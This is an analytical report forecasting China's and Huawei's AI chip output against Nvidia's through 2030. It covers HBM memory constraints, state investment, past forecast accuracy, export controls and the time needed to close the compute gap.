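The early years of the forecast are the most sensitive to delay. If the whole expansion runs six months late, the wafers available for 2026 chips fall by two thirds, but those for 2028 chips fall by only a quarter. Such a delay is quite likely. *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Wccftech) reported that CXMT planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not placed orders for mass production. As late as November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. This is further evidence that the estimate of 240,000 chips for 2026 is too high.

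CXMT also has a commercial reason to make less HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, at a much higher profit margin. Their path to 100,000 wafers assumes that the Chinese government will push CXMT to give up some of this profit. If memory prices stay high and the government pushes less than expected, the forecast will be too high even if CXMT solves every technical problem.

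### The optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM. This would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia's output would still be about seven times Huawei's even if it stopped growing in 2028.

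Most of the growth between 2028 and 2030 comes from a five- to sixfold increase in wafers. But the calculation also assumes that the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications, will have three times as much computing power per gigabyte as the 960. Without that improvement, the total would be only 4–6 million. Other estimates put China's DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month rather than 2 million, which would reduce that total further, to about 3–4 million.

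Huawei's main hope for much stronger chips is LogicFolding, its name for stacking two or more layers of logic. The first Ascend to use it should arrive in 2030, so it will add little AI compute before then. Stacking is also much harder for AI chips than for the phone chips on which Huawei is developing it. At the defect rate assumed earlier for SMIC, both dies work in about half of random pairs of phone dies, compared with just over 1% of pairs of very large AI dies. Huawei could avoid some of this loss by using smaller dies or testing them before bonding.

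### Why more memory closes only part of the gap

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |

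The gap in usable HBM between Nvidia and Huawei depends on both wafers and yields. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity in 2028. Huawei's share of CXMT's capacity, plus XMC's output, would be about 9% of the world total, while Epoch AI assumes Nvidia gets 44%. Nvidia would then have about five times as many wafers as Huawei, and better yields and earlier production would account for the remaining factor of two in the gap.

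Compute per gigabyte of memory is set to fall for Huawei and rise for Nvidia because the two companies are designing different kinds of chips. Huawei's Ascend 960 should have twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but three times the memory of the 950DT's 96-gigabyte version. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to have nearly three times the arithmetic speed of today's B300 and slightly less memory. Huawei's choice makes sense for inference, but each scarce gigabyte then adds less to the national compute total. While memory is short, replacing the 950DT with the 960 could even reduce Huawei's total H100-equivalents. This matters more now that Huawei has brought the training version of the 960 forward by nine months, as Peddie reports.

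The ninefold figure is uncertain because Nvidia has not decided how much memory the Rubin Ultra will have. Early reports said 1 terabyte, but Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes 256. With 1 terabyte per chip, the same memory would supply far fewer Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be only about threefold and the total gap roughly 30-fold.

If Huawei put more logic beside each gigabyte, SMIC's production could become the constraint. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share of the 2026 capacity at 43% and Cambricon's at 11%. On these figures, Huawei gets about 26,000 wafers a month. The earlier yield assumptions for SMIC imply 31 Ascend 950s per wafer, so Huawei's share would be enough for more than 9 million chips a year.

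Huawei is clearly not making that many. Its wafers also have to supply its phones, and the real yields may be worse. Still, memory looks like the tighter limit for Huawei. The limit may differ for smaller designers, since Liang and Li consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate obstacle than chip design. SMIC expects supplies to remain tight for at least another year (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). A forecast for all of China should therefore calculate the minimum of logic and memory separately for each designer. Adding up the country's logic and memory first would count Huawei's spare dies as if they could use other companies' memory.

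### What US$47.5 billion adds

Phase III of the Big Fund has 344 billion yuan of capital, or US$47.5 billion at the 2024 exchange rate. In 2025 alone, TSMC's capital spending was about US$41 billion, and that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, was about US$91 billion. The fund's capital might be spent over several years, which would make its annual spending much smaller than either company's.

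| Phase III spread over | US$ billion a year | Share of TSMC's 2025 capital spending | Share of Alphabet's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.5 | 23% | 10% |
| 15 years | 3.2 | 8% | 3% |

This comparison gives only a sense of scale. Phase III is one source of Chinese chip funding among several, TSMC's factories make many things besides AI chips, and Alphabet mostly buys equipment rather than making it. Private demand is also weaker in China. McGuire reported in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027.

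The next step is to identify which constraint the money relieves. HBM is the obvious candidate, but CXMT is not short of money. By Wang and colleagues' figures, it had revenue of US$7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of about 70%. That quarter's operating profit, about US$5 billion, is more than Phase III would spend in a year if it spread its capital over ten years. US Senator Banks's office (2026) put CXMT's market value at US$523 billion at the end of its first week of trading. Yet the company's flotation prospectus describes 29.5 billion yuan of planned investment without mentioning HBM.

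More state capital for CXMT might therefore add no HBM. An order from the government, or a promise to buy HBM at a price that competes with ordinary DRAM, could do more. Moving another 30,000 of CXMT's wafers a month to HBM would double its expected HBM capacity at the end of 2026, though CXMT would also need more stacking machines. Phase III's money is likely to matter more at companies that can't yet support themselves, such as makers of bonding machines, but these companies take longer to affect chip production.

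Timing reduces the effect further. CXMT builds a cleanroom in about 12 months, compared with 21 to 24 for most of the industry, according to TweakTown. Turning a wafer into a finished chip takes another five months. If installing and testing the machines takes six months, a new factory that CXMT starts funding in January 2027 would produce its first AI chips around the end of 2028. At the usual construction speed, they would arrive in late 2029.

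Only money spent by the end of 2026 can therefore do much for output in 2028. On a ten-year schedule, that is 26% of Phase III. Suppose a fifth of it goes to HBM, and half of that pays for factories nobody would otherwise have built. The additional investment is

US$47.5 billion × 0.26 × 0.20 × 0.50 ≈ US$1.2 billion.

If each 1,000 wafers a month of HBM capacity costs US$160 million, this money buys capacity for about 7,700 wafers a month. With the yields used above, and if all the memory goes into 950DTs, that capacity adds about 145,000 H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia should make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so a fund that looked as big as TSMC's annual investment would add compute equal to about 0.15% of Nvidia's output that year.

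The fractions and the cost are invented, and a forecaster should replace them as better evidence appears. Even if all the money spent by then went to HBM and none of it replaced other funding, the result would be ten times larger but still only about 1.5% of Nvidia's output. For China, the same amount would more than double the supply of chips with domestic memory.

### How earlier forecasts did

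Huawei doesn't publish its production figures, so the only way to score past forecasts is against later estimates. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, which are uncertain, particularly for 2026.

| Forecast | Year | Predicted | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 chips | 800,000 |
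| The same | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 chips with Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2026 | 1.6 million dies | About 3 million |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 2026 | 1 million chips (median), 2 million (high) | 1.5 million |

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 was too low by a factor of four as a forecast of finished chips, because Huawei still had TSMC's dies and a large stock of foreign HBM and could use both regardless of what Chinese factories made that year. As an estimate of fully Chinese production, the figure would have been too high.

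Others made a similar mistake. In July 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascends in 2024 and was targeting 400,000 for 2025. Patel and colleagues later counted 507,000 for 2024, so the forecasts for 2025 probably started from too low a base. Epoch AI also extrapolated past growth in memory bandwidth and thought Chinese chips might match Western ones in the next generation, but Huawei's 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. The same article's more cautious prediction, that China would remain at least one generation behind, has been correct so far.

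Patel and colleagues came closest for 2025 because they counted the stockpiles. But they published in September, when most of the year was over, and Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' research in parts of its own model, so their figure and Epoch AI's aren't fully independent. Their success in forecasting how many chips Chinese HBM would supply in 2026 was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. They expected 2 million stacks and assumed these would go into 910Cs, which need eight each. Epoch AI's figures imply that only about 1.2 million stacks reached Huawei, but the 950DT needs only four. Their forecast for Huawei's total was too low because they considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale AI work.

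Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to use 1.6 million dies in 2026 to make only 700,000 chips: 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four. The plans included nothing like the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei seems to have made. Its total output seems to have been very close to 1.6 million chips, so a reader who mistook the dies for chips would have forecast it almost correctly.

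The later estimate falls halfway between McGuire's two scenarios. For 2025, however, his median of 400,000 was half the later estimate. His high scenario of 800,000, which he considered higher than most analysts expected, nearly matched it. He also wrote that SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis's own article gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000–300,000 for 2026.

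Analysts have been too pessimistic about how many chips Huawei could finish, but their forecasts of when Chinese factories would supply the parts have tended to be too optimistic. A Financial Times report relayed by Geopolitechs said that Huawei was building three chip fabs that would together surpass SMIC's output on comparable lines. One could start by the end of the year and the other two the year after. But in 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. CXMT's HBM3 also missed its forecast date.

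### Rules for the next forecast

A forecaster should discount an announced sum before using it. They should remove money counted twice, such as the 60 billion yuan that Phase III is passing to the national AI fund, then spread the rest over the years in which companies will spend it, split it by stage of production, and subtract the part that replaces other funding. It also seems reasonable to start by assuming that a Chinese factory making a product for the first time will run six months to a year behind its announced date. CXMT's fast construction is a reason not to assume a much longer delay for ordinary DRAM.

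The binding constraint predicts national AI compute better than the budget does. For 2027, the most useful numbers are how many HBM wafers CXMT makes and their yield, both of which can change quickly without any new fund. Notebookcheck says CXMT could move from trial production of HBM3E to high volume within weeks, and expects its total capacity to eventually reach 600,000 wafers a month. Such a fast ramp-up is hard to reconcile with a yield of 20–30%, and the larger capacity would add little AI compute if most of the wafers become ordinary DRAM.

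Self-sufficiency rates are a poor basis for forecasting national AI compute. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a projection that China will supply 66% of its own advanced-node chips by 2035. Without a forecast of total demand, that percentage can't be converted into a number of chips.

The constraint can also change during the forecast period. Huawei announced in November 2026 that it would disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). This could increase the bandwidth of each stack, but Huawei would still need wafers and a good yield to make more stacks. A breakthrough in stacking yield would increase the number of chips more, even if the memory were no faster.

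The upper tail should be wider than the lower one, mainly because of foreign supply. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find that memory themselves. Smugglers attach the memory to processors weak enough to pass export rules, which are based on processing power, and workshops in China then remove it. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

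Price limits how much memory Huawei can smuggle. A Shenzhen broker said an HBM3E unit now cost about US$4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. A 960DT would need eight to twelve units, so its memory alone would cost US$32,000–48,000, more than the US$20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a whole 950DT. Epoch AI also considered a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, which would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over US$40 billion at US$15 a gigabyte, and at least US$300 billion at the broker's price.

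A change in policy could have a larger effect than smuggling. China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, and Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough memory Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. These would have provided about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Huawei's actual output. Imports of finished chips could matter as much. The 3 million H200s in one of McGuire's scenarios for 2026 would have provided more than three times Huawei's output for the year, but Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero. A forecast of China's installed compute should include these decisions as separate scenarios, since averaging them with ordinary production growth would describe an unlikely outcome.

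A forecast for Huawei's output in 2028 might therefore look like this, with invented probabilities:

| What happens | Probability | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| HBM production slips or yields stall | 25% | 0.5 |
| Chinese HBM grows as Epoch AI expects | 45% | 1 |
| Smuggled HBM and chips without HBM add to this | 20% | 2.5 |
| Controls loosen, or stacking yields improve sharply | 10% | 6 |

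The median is 1 million, but the average is about 1.7 million because the unlikely cases are much larger. Even in the most favourable of the four cases, Huawei would make only about 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

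## How long a national compute gap lasts

In 2026 Nvidia makes about 26 times as much AI compute as Huawei. That ratio could be nearly the same in 2030 even if Chinese memory production grows as fast as optimists hope, because Nvidia's output is growing too. Other gaps between China and the leaders are smaller, and some could shift a lot within months if the US or China changed its trade rules.

### Measures that disagree

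A gap in yearly output is the difference between what two companies or countries make in a year. A gap in installed stock is the difference in total compute available to them, including imported and older chips. Analysts often measure a gap in chip quality in years, by how long ago the leader first sold a chip as good as the follower's best. Usable compute, which accounts for software, networks and breakdowns, is the hardest to measure.

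ChinaTalk estimated China's stock in early 2026 by adding up four sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers' chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague's estimate, worked backwards from the compute that Chinese AI models need, was nearly the same. The world's leading chip designers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so the rest of the world had roughly six times as much compute as China.

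The stock gap is much smaller than the output gap because China spent years importing and renting chips. The stock gap should grow if China loses those sources. If all of Nvidia's 2026 output went to other countries and China added only the 1 million or so H100-equivalents its own designers make, the stock gap would grow from 6-fold to nearly 11-fold in a year, even with China's stock growing by a third.

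Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. But Nvidia's best chip is now about 7 times as fast as Huawei's on paper, and should be about 17.5 times as fast next year. The speed ratio can grow while the lag in years stays the same, because the ratio also depends on how quickly the leader improves. A four-year lag is a 6.6-fold gap if the leader's chips improve by 60% a year (1.6⁴) and a 16-fold gap if they double every year (2⁴).

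The ratio was falling until recently. In July 2025 Epoch AI found that it had shrunk from about 10 in 2018 to 3, measured at 16-bit precision. It has risen since then partly because the newer comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia has made very fast. But TSMC made many of the dies for the Ascend 910C, the Chinese chip in the 2025 comparison. The gap narrowed while Chinese designers could use Taiwanese factories and widened as they came to depend on SMIC.

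Better software could narrow the gap in usable compute again. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C does about 60% of the work of an H100, while its specifications suggest 76%, so software improvements could recover some of the difference. Such gains can be large. In a test cited by Epoch AI, changing only the inference software on an Nvidia system raised its output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second per chip. Chinese developers have a strong reason to find similar improvements for Ascend chips because they can't get enough other chips.

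### The closing time

Suppose the leader makes R times as much as the follower, and their outputs multiply by gL and gF each year. They become equal when R × gL^t = gF^t, so the closing time in years is

t = ln(R) ÷ (ln gF − ln gL).

The table gives the result for R = 26.

| Leader's output each year | Follower grows 1.6-fold | Doubles | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Never | Never | 8.0 years | 4.7 years |
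| Grows 1.5-fold | 50 years | 11.3 years | 4.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Grows 1.25-fold | 13.2 years | 6.9 years | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |
| Stays the same | 6.9 years | 4.7 years | 3.0 years | 2.4 years |

The top left cell is closest to the present. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's output will roughly double each year until 2028. Huawei's compute grew by about 60% in 2026, so the gap is widening. The part of Huawei's output that uses Chinese HBM is growing faster, so Nvidia's lead over that part should halve to about 100-fold by 2028. If that lead kept halving every two years, it would last another 13 years, until about 2041.

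Projections that assume constant growth are poor predictions over long periods because nobody sustains a constant rate. A follower that tripled its output every year for eight years would make more than 6,500 times as much as at the start. A large gap is therefore more likely to close because the leader slows down than because the follower keeps growing that fast. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei in 2030, Nvidia is about 7-fold ahead if it stops growing in 2028, but 22- to 33-fold ahead if it keeps doubling its output.

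The follower may not need parity. If it triples its output each year while the leader doubles, the gap falls from 26-fold to 5-fold in about four years. A one-off k-fold increase in the follower's output shortens the wait by ln(k) ÷ (ln gF − ln gL) years, where gF and gL are the follower's and leader's annual growth factors, so a doubling would save 1.7 years here. If the follower then grew no faster than the leader, the doubling would halve the gap once but never close it.

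### Buying and renting Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's sales in China later rose from zero. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports US$2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, from the family of chips that includes the H200. At an assumed US$30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips had more than a third of the computing power of Huawei's average quarterly output. In November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments and had no plans for more, but did not explain why.

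The main obstacle seems to be the Chinese government. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because it had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Those chips would provide more compute than all the AI chips with main parts made in Chinese factories in 2026. Weak demand does not explain the stockpile, since an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier.

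China's government lets in some chips, and several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allows each approved company up to about 100,000, but most must stay outside mainland China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. If each card has between a tenth and a third of an H100's computing power, which is a guess, the order would add 0.3 to 1 million H100-equivalents.

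In December 2025 McGuire argued that China's refusal to import Nvidia's H20 chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. The chips in Hong Kong make this less convincing, because the United States has since offered a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power and China has still accepted very few of them.

Imported chips would raise China's stock of compute immediately but would not help its chip factories grow. They might even slow that growth if they replaced orders for Huawei's Ascend chips, because SMIC and CXMT need production experience to improve. But while Huawei is selling every chip it can make, imports mostly add to China's total compute.

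Renting avoids Chinese import limits altogether and supplies more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. The US Commerce Department restricted it in November 2026 with a rule that BIS (2026), its export-control bureau, described as a way to stop companies getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the main terms:

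- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of processing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.
- Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

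An H100 has 15,832 of these units (1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, multiplied by 8), so the threshold is only about 760 H100s. If the United States refused every licence and data centres complied, China would lose about 1 million H100-equivalents. On ChinaTalk's figures, China's stock would fall to 1.8 million and the stock gap would widen from 6-fold to 10-fold, with no change in Chinese chip production.

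The effect will probably be smaller. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company could rent smaller amounts from many unconnected sites. That would work for inference but not for training a large model. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires overseas data centres to identify their end users. The House of Representatives has passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would make the restriction harder for a later administration to withdraw.

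### Huawei's stacked logic

LogicFolding is Huawei's plan to get round the limit on SMIC's transistor density by stacking circuits. Huawei divides a block of logic between two dies and joins them face to face with hybrid bonding, the solderless method YMTC uses for flash memory. Some signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, so the circuit runs faster or uses less power. Two layers also fit up to twice as many transistors into the same area.

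According to Huawei, its first folded phone chip, released in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its 2025 chip. Huawei measured a 41% cut in power use and a 13% gain in speed at different voltages, so the chip doesn't achieve both at once. Huawei plans to increase density from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, which it compares to a 1.4 nm process. Its density figures aren't directly comparable with TSMC's, because Huawei gives 155 million for the 2025 chip, while SemiAnalysis measured only 113 million for the SMIC process used to make it.

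LogicFolding shrinks a chip's footprint but doesn't reduce the silicon it needs, since two layers still need two dies. If SMIC's wafers were the constraint, it would add little to national output. It could help more while memory is scarce, because a folded chip can put more arithmetic next to each gigabyte of HBM. Huawei also hopes to stack memory directly on logic. Today data enters and leaves a die through its edges, so doubling the die's length and width quadruples the area for computing but only doubles the edge for connections. Stacking would allow connections across the whole face of the die, so they would grow as fast as the computing area.

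The first folded Ascend, due in 2030, will produce hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, which makes cooling much harder. Chinese companies can still import the bonding machines, and demand for them seems strong. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Huawei may find it harder to stack three or more layers, because that depends on the restricted tools for making vertical connections through a die.

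Nvidia should adopt stacked logic before Huawei does. Nvidia's Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic made with TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for Huawei's unstacked Ascend chip that year. Stacking will therefore widen the gap in chip quality for at least two years before it can help Huawei narrow it.

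### A Chinese EUV machine or an American slump

A working EUV machine would let SMIC print denser chips in fewer steps. SMIC still uses DUV machines for its best chips, and people close to the Chinese EUV project consider 2030 realistic for the project's first working chips. Earlier reports were too optimistic. CSIS, for example, relayed a claim that Huawei was aiming for 5 nm production with its own machine in 2026 and volume manufacturing in 2027. Even matching TSMC's density would only about halve the output gap, and that assumes Huawei could get enough memory.

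A slump in American investment could narrow the gap sooner. The fall in chip shares in autumn 2026 will affect compute only if cloud companies cut their orders. If Nvidia's output stayed flat for two years while Huawei's kept growing by 60% a year, the gap would shrink from 26-fold to 10-fold. Huawei would be fairly well protected from a global slump because it can't meet current demand for its chips. Lower memory prices would reduce CXMT's profits, but it would also give up less profit by making HBM instead of ordinary DRAM.

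Nvidia's suppliers are still preparing for growth. Epoch AI expects SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by 2030. The companies could cut back these plans, but factories already under construction will add capacity for several years.

### Tighter controls on tools

The most important pending restriction is the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to US$9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The United States would first press the Netherlands and Japan to match its controls and could then act alone, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The Dutch government and members of parliament oppose the bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) suggests the bill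 won't pass soon.

The servicing ban could matter more than the sales ban at first. The sales ban slows the growth of Chinese fabs, but without spare parts and maintenance, fabs may also get less out of the machines they already have, including the DUV machines that CXMT uses to make memory. The equipment that Chinese companies have stockpiled is also less useful if nobody can repair it.

### Screens, solar panels, airliners and engines

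China's record in other industries gives some idea of how long state-backed catching up takes.

| Industry | Start of the main push | Result | Foreign technology | Did the frontier keep moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD screens | 2003 | Largest producer after about 15 years | Bought a Korean company and foreign tools | Slowly; leaders moved to OLED |
| Solar panels | About 2001 | Largest producer after about 7 years | Bought foreign production lines | Slowly, near a physical limit |
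| Airliners | 2008 | In service after 15 years, but still far behind | Imports engines and other key systems | Slowly |
| Jet engines | 1980s | Fighter engines after over 20 years; airliner engine still in tests in 2025 | Foreign makers guard the core technology | Steadily |

In displays, the state-backed company BOE bought the South Korean LCD maker Hydis in 2003, which gave it patents and experienced engineers. Chinese companies then built ever larger factories, often with local governments as investors, and accepted years of losses. By 2022 Samsung had stopped making LCDs. South Korean companies kept their lead longer in OLED, a newer kind of screen, so China closed the gap most completely in LCDs, where the technology had stopped changing quickly.

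Catching up in solar panels was even easier, because Chinese manufacturers could buy complete production lines abroad and sell the panels in Germany, where subsidies had created a large market. Ordinary silicon cells can convert at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity, so the leaders could not get far ahead.

A latecomer is much better off when the frontier moves slowly. If a technology improves by 5% a year, a follower four years behind is only about 18% worse. If it doubles every year, as Nvidia's total output roughly does, the same lag leaves a 16-fold gap.

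But airliners improve slowly too, and China is still far behind. The state-owned manufacturer COMAC launched its C919 programme in 2008, and the plane entered airline service in 2023. COMAC delivered about a dozen in 2024, while Airbus delivered 766 aircraft. The C919 uses engines from an American-French company, and in 2025 the US government suspended exports of engine technology to COMAC for several weeks. China's own airliner engine has taken longer to develop because it needs materials and manufacturing skills that foreign companies don't sell.

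Access to production technology explains the difference better than state persistence, since the state was persistent in all four industries. Flash memory resembles displays, because YMTC could buy most of the machines it needed, while advanced logic is closer to jet engines.

CSIS suggests that China could also catch up by skipping an established technology for a newer one. China came to lead in electric cars without first mastering combustion engines, and Huawei grew in telecoms by selling internet-based calling instead of traditional switches. In AI, the equivalent might be algorithms that need much less computing or a way to train one model across distant data centres. These would make China's existing compute more useful, but American companies could adopt them too, especially if Chinese developers publish them. Huawei's own plans mostly follow Nvidia's path of larger packages, faster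 memory and stacked logic, a few years later.

### Past 2030 or sooner

Projections strongly suggest that the gap in yearly output will last past 2030. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much compute as Nvidia. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei is still far behind in 2030.

The national total may matter less if, as CSIS argues, China only needs one laboratory with enough compute to compete. CSIS thought China could perhaps match future training clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips. That was reasonable given the number of chips in China, but the largest sites have grown very fast. McGuire put the biggest data centre in December 2025 at the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. Less than a year later, Colossus 2 had four times that much compute, and about 14 times as much as Huawei's Horinger site. China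 probably has enough chips to build something much larger than Horinger, but it would have to take them from companies that need them for other work.

The strongest argument that the gap will erode faster is that export controls speed up China's self-sufficiency. ASML says that blocking its sales would accelerate China's own toolmaking. It has an interest in saying so, since China provides about a fifth of its revenue this year, but it could still be right. Controls reduce what China can make now but may raise its growth rate by giving Chinese toolmakers customers. If controls halved Chinese output but increased its yearly growth from 2.5-fold to 3-fold, output would exceed what it would have been without controls after 3.8 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2). If growth rose only to 2.6-fold, this would take nearly 18 years.

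Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Chinese toolmakers grew quickly after the 2022 controls, but Huawei's AI compute is growing more slowly than Nvidia's, so any acceleration has not yet narrowed the output gap. The H200s in Hong Kong also suggest that relaxing controls would not undo the push for self-sufficiency, since Beijing kept limiting imports after Washington allowed them. If the Chinese government is already that determined, further controls on tools would add little to its motivation, but would deprive Chinese chipmakers of machines they can't yet replace.
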